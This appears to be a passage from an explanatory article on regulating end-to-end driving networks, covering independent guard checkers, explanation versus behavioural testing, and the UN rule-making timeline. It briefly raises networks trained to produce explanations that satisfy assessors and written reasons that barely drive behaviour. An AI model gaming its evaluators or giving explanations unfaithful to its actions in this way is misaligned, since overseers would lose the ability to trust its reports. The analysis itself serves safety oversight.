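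The guard therefore needs measurements that don't fail together with the planner's. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles, and the guard misses one dangerous path in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. But if fog causes 5 per cent of the planner's dangerous proposals and also stops the guard from detecting them, one gets through about every 168,000 miles. A guard that takes its distances from the planner's own vision encoder would be especially prone to such shared failures.

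Some guards are complex too. Waymo's onboard checker is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning as well as hard limits from physics and traffic law. The limits may be readable, but any learned part of the checker needs its own safety argument, and an inspector could also ask what that part optimises for.

Even a perfect guard can't specify how to drive. Thousands of trajectories may satisfy RSS at any moment, including waiting forever, and the network still chooses among them. A collision rule allows the car to cross an empty junction on red. Engineers can add a rule about red lights, but then they need another for when a police officer waves the car through. Someone also has to anticipate school buses, closed lanes and rolling roadblocks before the guard can cover them.

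### Is measured behaviour enough?

One argument for approving a planner whose objective is unknown is that examiners pass learner drivers without inspecting their brains. An examiner watches the person drive for well under an hour, and the law deals with later mistakes through penalties and insurance. Supporters of this argument can add that human drivers often explain their own mistakes unreliably.

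At an early session of the UN group on automated vehicles, a Russian expert proposed treating AI as ordinary software that needs no design rules of its own, and using audits to handle the risk. But according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, he also said that nobody can verify an AI system's performance, which is hard to reconcile with relying on measured behaviour. In 2022 a French expert told the same group that transparency was the basis for trust in AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

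When a car has no driver, liability moves to the manufacturer. Ian Horrocks, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* (June 2026) that the manufacturer must then be able to explain exactly why the car behaved as it did. He cites reports from London of a self-driving car entering a taped-off crime scene and of repeated turns into a no-through road. He proposes a layer of explicit rules that checks manoeuvres against traffic law, so that engineers can trace decisions back to the rules.

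Horrocks has a commercial interest in this because he co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which makes reasoning software. The company, now owned by Samsung, has demonstrated such a layer with Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts maker FORVIA HELLA. Larkin (2026) writes in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* that the layer can provide deterministic evidence of why a car made each decision.

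This overstates what a rule layer can do when a network still proposes the path. An engineer can use the log to prove that the path broke no encoded rule, but not to find out why the network chose it over the many others that would have passed. If turning into the no-through road was legal, a log of traffic-law checks would show no violation on any of the visits. The layer would be more useful at the crime scene, if the car's perception system recognised the tape.

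The argument for explanation is stronger when it starts from how networks differ from people. A short driving test works partly because the examiner can assume a lot about the learner. A learner who stops at three red lights is almost certainly stopping because they are red, whereas a network may be stopping for the car ahead. A bad habit in a network also affects the whole fleet at once, rather than one car at a time.

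*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends that AI systems show how specific inputs led to specific decisions, so that known risks don't return. It also warns against simple comparisons with human crash rates, because automation may change who bears the risk. For example, total injuries might halve while injuries to wheelchair users rise.

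There are two good arguments for approving a planner on its behaviour. The first is that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, whatever their planner optimises for, so keeping them off the road until somebody could explain the network would probably have meant more injuries. The second is that today's explanations are often wrong. Alpamayo's written reasons have only a limited influence on its path, and most of the positive concept readings in Motional's test planner were false. If regulators required an explanation for every decision, developers could train networks to produce text that satisfies assessors. It would be safer to design a test for each concern, such as a red light with no car ahead, and require the car to pass it.

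That works for problems somebody has already thought of. An explanation is most valuable when it suggests a test nobody had thought of, as when a concept reading below 1 per cent led Motional's engineers to discover that their planner received no data on cyclists. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be fully reliable, because engineers can check what it suggests by experiment.

Measured behaviour is a reasonable basis for approving a car in the conditions where developers have tested it, with a guard and monitoring in case they missed something. It is a weaker basis for extending the approval to a new city or a new version of the network, because the old results may not carry over.

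### What legibility costs

Making a planner easier to understand has mostly had little effect on its driving where researchers have measured it. Routing Motional's planner through named concepts barely changed its simulated results, and rewarding a driving model for consistent traces added only 15 centimetres to its path error. Delay may be a bigger drawback, since writing the trace took up most of Alpamayo-R1's planning time. Engineers still often assume that a planner people can understand must drive worse. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) call this the safety-explainability trade-off in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and argue that explanations can themselves contribute to safety analysis.

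These are the drawbacks of making a planner only partly legible, since neither the concept names nor the traces fully explain the path. Nobody has built a ten-billion-parameter planner whose objective engineers can read in full, so the drawbacks of doing that are unknown.

### End-to-end networks in the next UN rules

The UN rules may eventually treat end-to-end networks separately. Japan submitted a paper on them in October 2026, which is summarised on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan warns that outsiders can see little of how these networks make decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. It proposes to list the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary.

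The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage data, training, testing and changes to their models. This would avoid product-specific AI tests and repeat approvals for each model update. It would suit companies that update their software every few weeks, but it would depend heavily on their internal checks, because retraining can change which cues a planner uses.

The working group responsible for the next phase first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to its request for authorisation on GlobalAutoRegs, it expects to produce intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. Its terms of reference call for performance-based and technology-neutral proposals, which would make it hard to include a requirement that applies only to end-to-end networks. The group could instead require every manufacturer to reproduce a serious incident and identify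 its cause. This requirement would apply to all designs, but it would be much harder to meet with a large network than with hand-written rules.
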